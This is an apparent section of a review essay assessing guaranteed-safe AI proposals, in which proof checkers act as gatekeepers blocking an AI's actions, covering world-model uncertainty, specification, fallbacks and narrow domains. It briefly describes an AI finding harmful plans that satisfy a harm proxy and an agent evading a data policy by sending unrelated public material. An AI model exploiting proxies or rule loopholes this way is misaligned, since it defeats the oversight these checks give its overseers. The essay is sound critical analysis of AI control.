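Proponents argue that people don't need to understand an AI or its proofs to rely on them. Dalrymple and colleagues, like Tegmark and Omohundro, base their arguments on the fact that a short program can check a proof, no matter how capable the system that found it.

This is the least controversial premise. Every shield in this section already blocks actions proposed by a model that nobody fully understands. It requires every relevant action to pass through the checker, which Shivakumar and colleagues list among their assumptions. It also requires the AI to find the proofs. If the AI can't find a proof for a good plan, the gatekeeper has to reject the plan, which reduces performance but not safety.

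A valid proof still depends on its specifications and assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about these. Ammann writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine carefully.

### Can the world model be good enough?

Sceptics argue that the world is too complex to model accurately enough for a meaningful proof. Zheng and colleagues support formal methods but acknowledge that in open environments the link between what sensors observe and the concepts in a model is often incomplete, and that better perception alone can't remove this uncertainty.

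Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.001 guarantees only a 37% chance of safety, while an ε of 0.00001 guarantees 99%. To use the formula, someone has to justify the value of ε. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI will probably create situations without precedent. They use this to argue against relying on tests, but it is just as much a problem for estimating ε from past data.

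Their second reply is that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. If so, it must be possible to predict the world accurately, and people should be able to build accurate models too. This is a good argument that such models can exist, but a weaker one that people can check them, because the AI's predictions might depend on billions of parameters that nobody can interpret.

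The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and outside experts can then challenge them. This is an advantage over leaving assumptions hidden in a test procedure, but stating an assumption explicitly doesn't make it more likely to be true.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of possible human behaviour and requiring the plan to be safe for all of it. The delivery robot's rule does this by allowing for people walking in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. This works well for physical movement, but possible reactions to an email vary so widely that some reader might respond harmfully to almost any message, and the gatekeeper would have to block nearly everything.

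### Can anyone write the specification?

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could use a measurable proxy for harm, but a capable AI that searches for plans satisfying the proxy may find harmful ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

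*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody designing an agent can list all the ways it might fail. The paper concludes that a single layer of enforcement can't be enough, however well engineers build it.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions conflict. That should reduce oversights, though people would still have to decide which version they want. Engineers can sometimes specify the behaviour of a whole system without specifying each part. For example, they can define a collision for a self-driving car without defining what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image.

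### Harm through permitted actions

A related objection is that an AI can do harm while obeying every rule. The misleading email is one example, and *Tether* excludes attacks that break none of its rules. In a more ordinary case from Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent is allowed to send Alice the public part of a report. If the policy requires the text to be public but not to come from that report, the agent can send her unrelated public material instead.

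The usual reply is to restrict AI to narrow domains, where its outputs have few possible meanings. For example, a production schedule for power stations consists of numbers, and engineers already know how to calculate their main effects. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest early applications with short specifications, such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make listed pathogens, or computer hardware that works only in permitted locations. They argue that these partial successes would be useful even if the more ambitious plans fail.

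A short specification covers less, though. A rule against listed pathogens doesn't protect against unlisted ones. Dalrymple and colleagues also give a broader example, which is to reject any sequence that could help produce something harmful to health. That would require a detailed model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

Restricting systems to narrow domains therefore answers the objection for those systems. It doesn't make a general-purpose assistant safe, because much of the assistant's value comes from writing, advising and negotiating, whose effects depend on how people respond.

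### When there is no safe fallback

A gatekeeper also needs a fallback for when it rejects a plan. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that switching off an AI can be dangerous, for example if it is driving a car. They propose a trustworthy backup system that can bring the machine to a safe state, with a simpler specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. The backup would also take over if observations showed that the world model was wrong. They also suggest approving the AI for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. A shorter period makes the proof easier because it has to cover fewer future events.

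These replies work where a safe state exists and the backup can reach it in time. An electricity network could plausibly return to its conventional control system if the AI's plan had left it enough spare capacity. Dalrymple and colleagues' most ambitious example is an AI that designs interventions to stabilise the Earth's climate. If the gatekeeper detected signs halfway through an intervention that its world model might be wrong, stopping and continuing could both do serious harm, and no backup could restore the earlier climate quickly.
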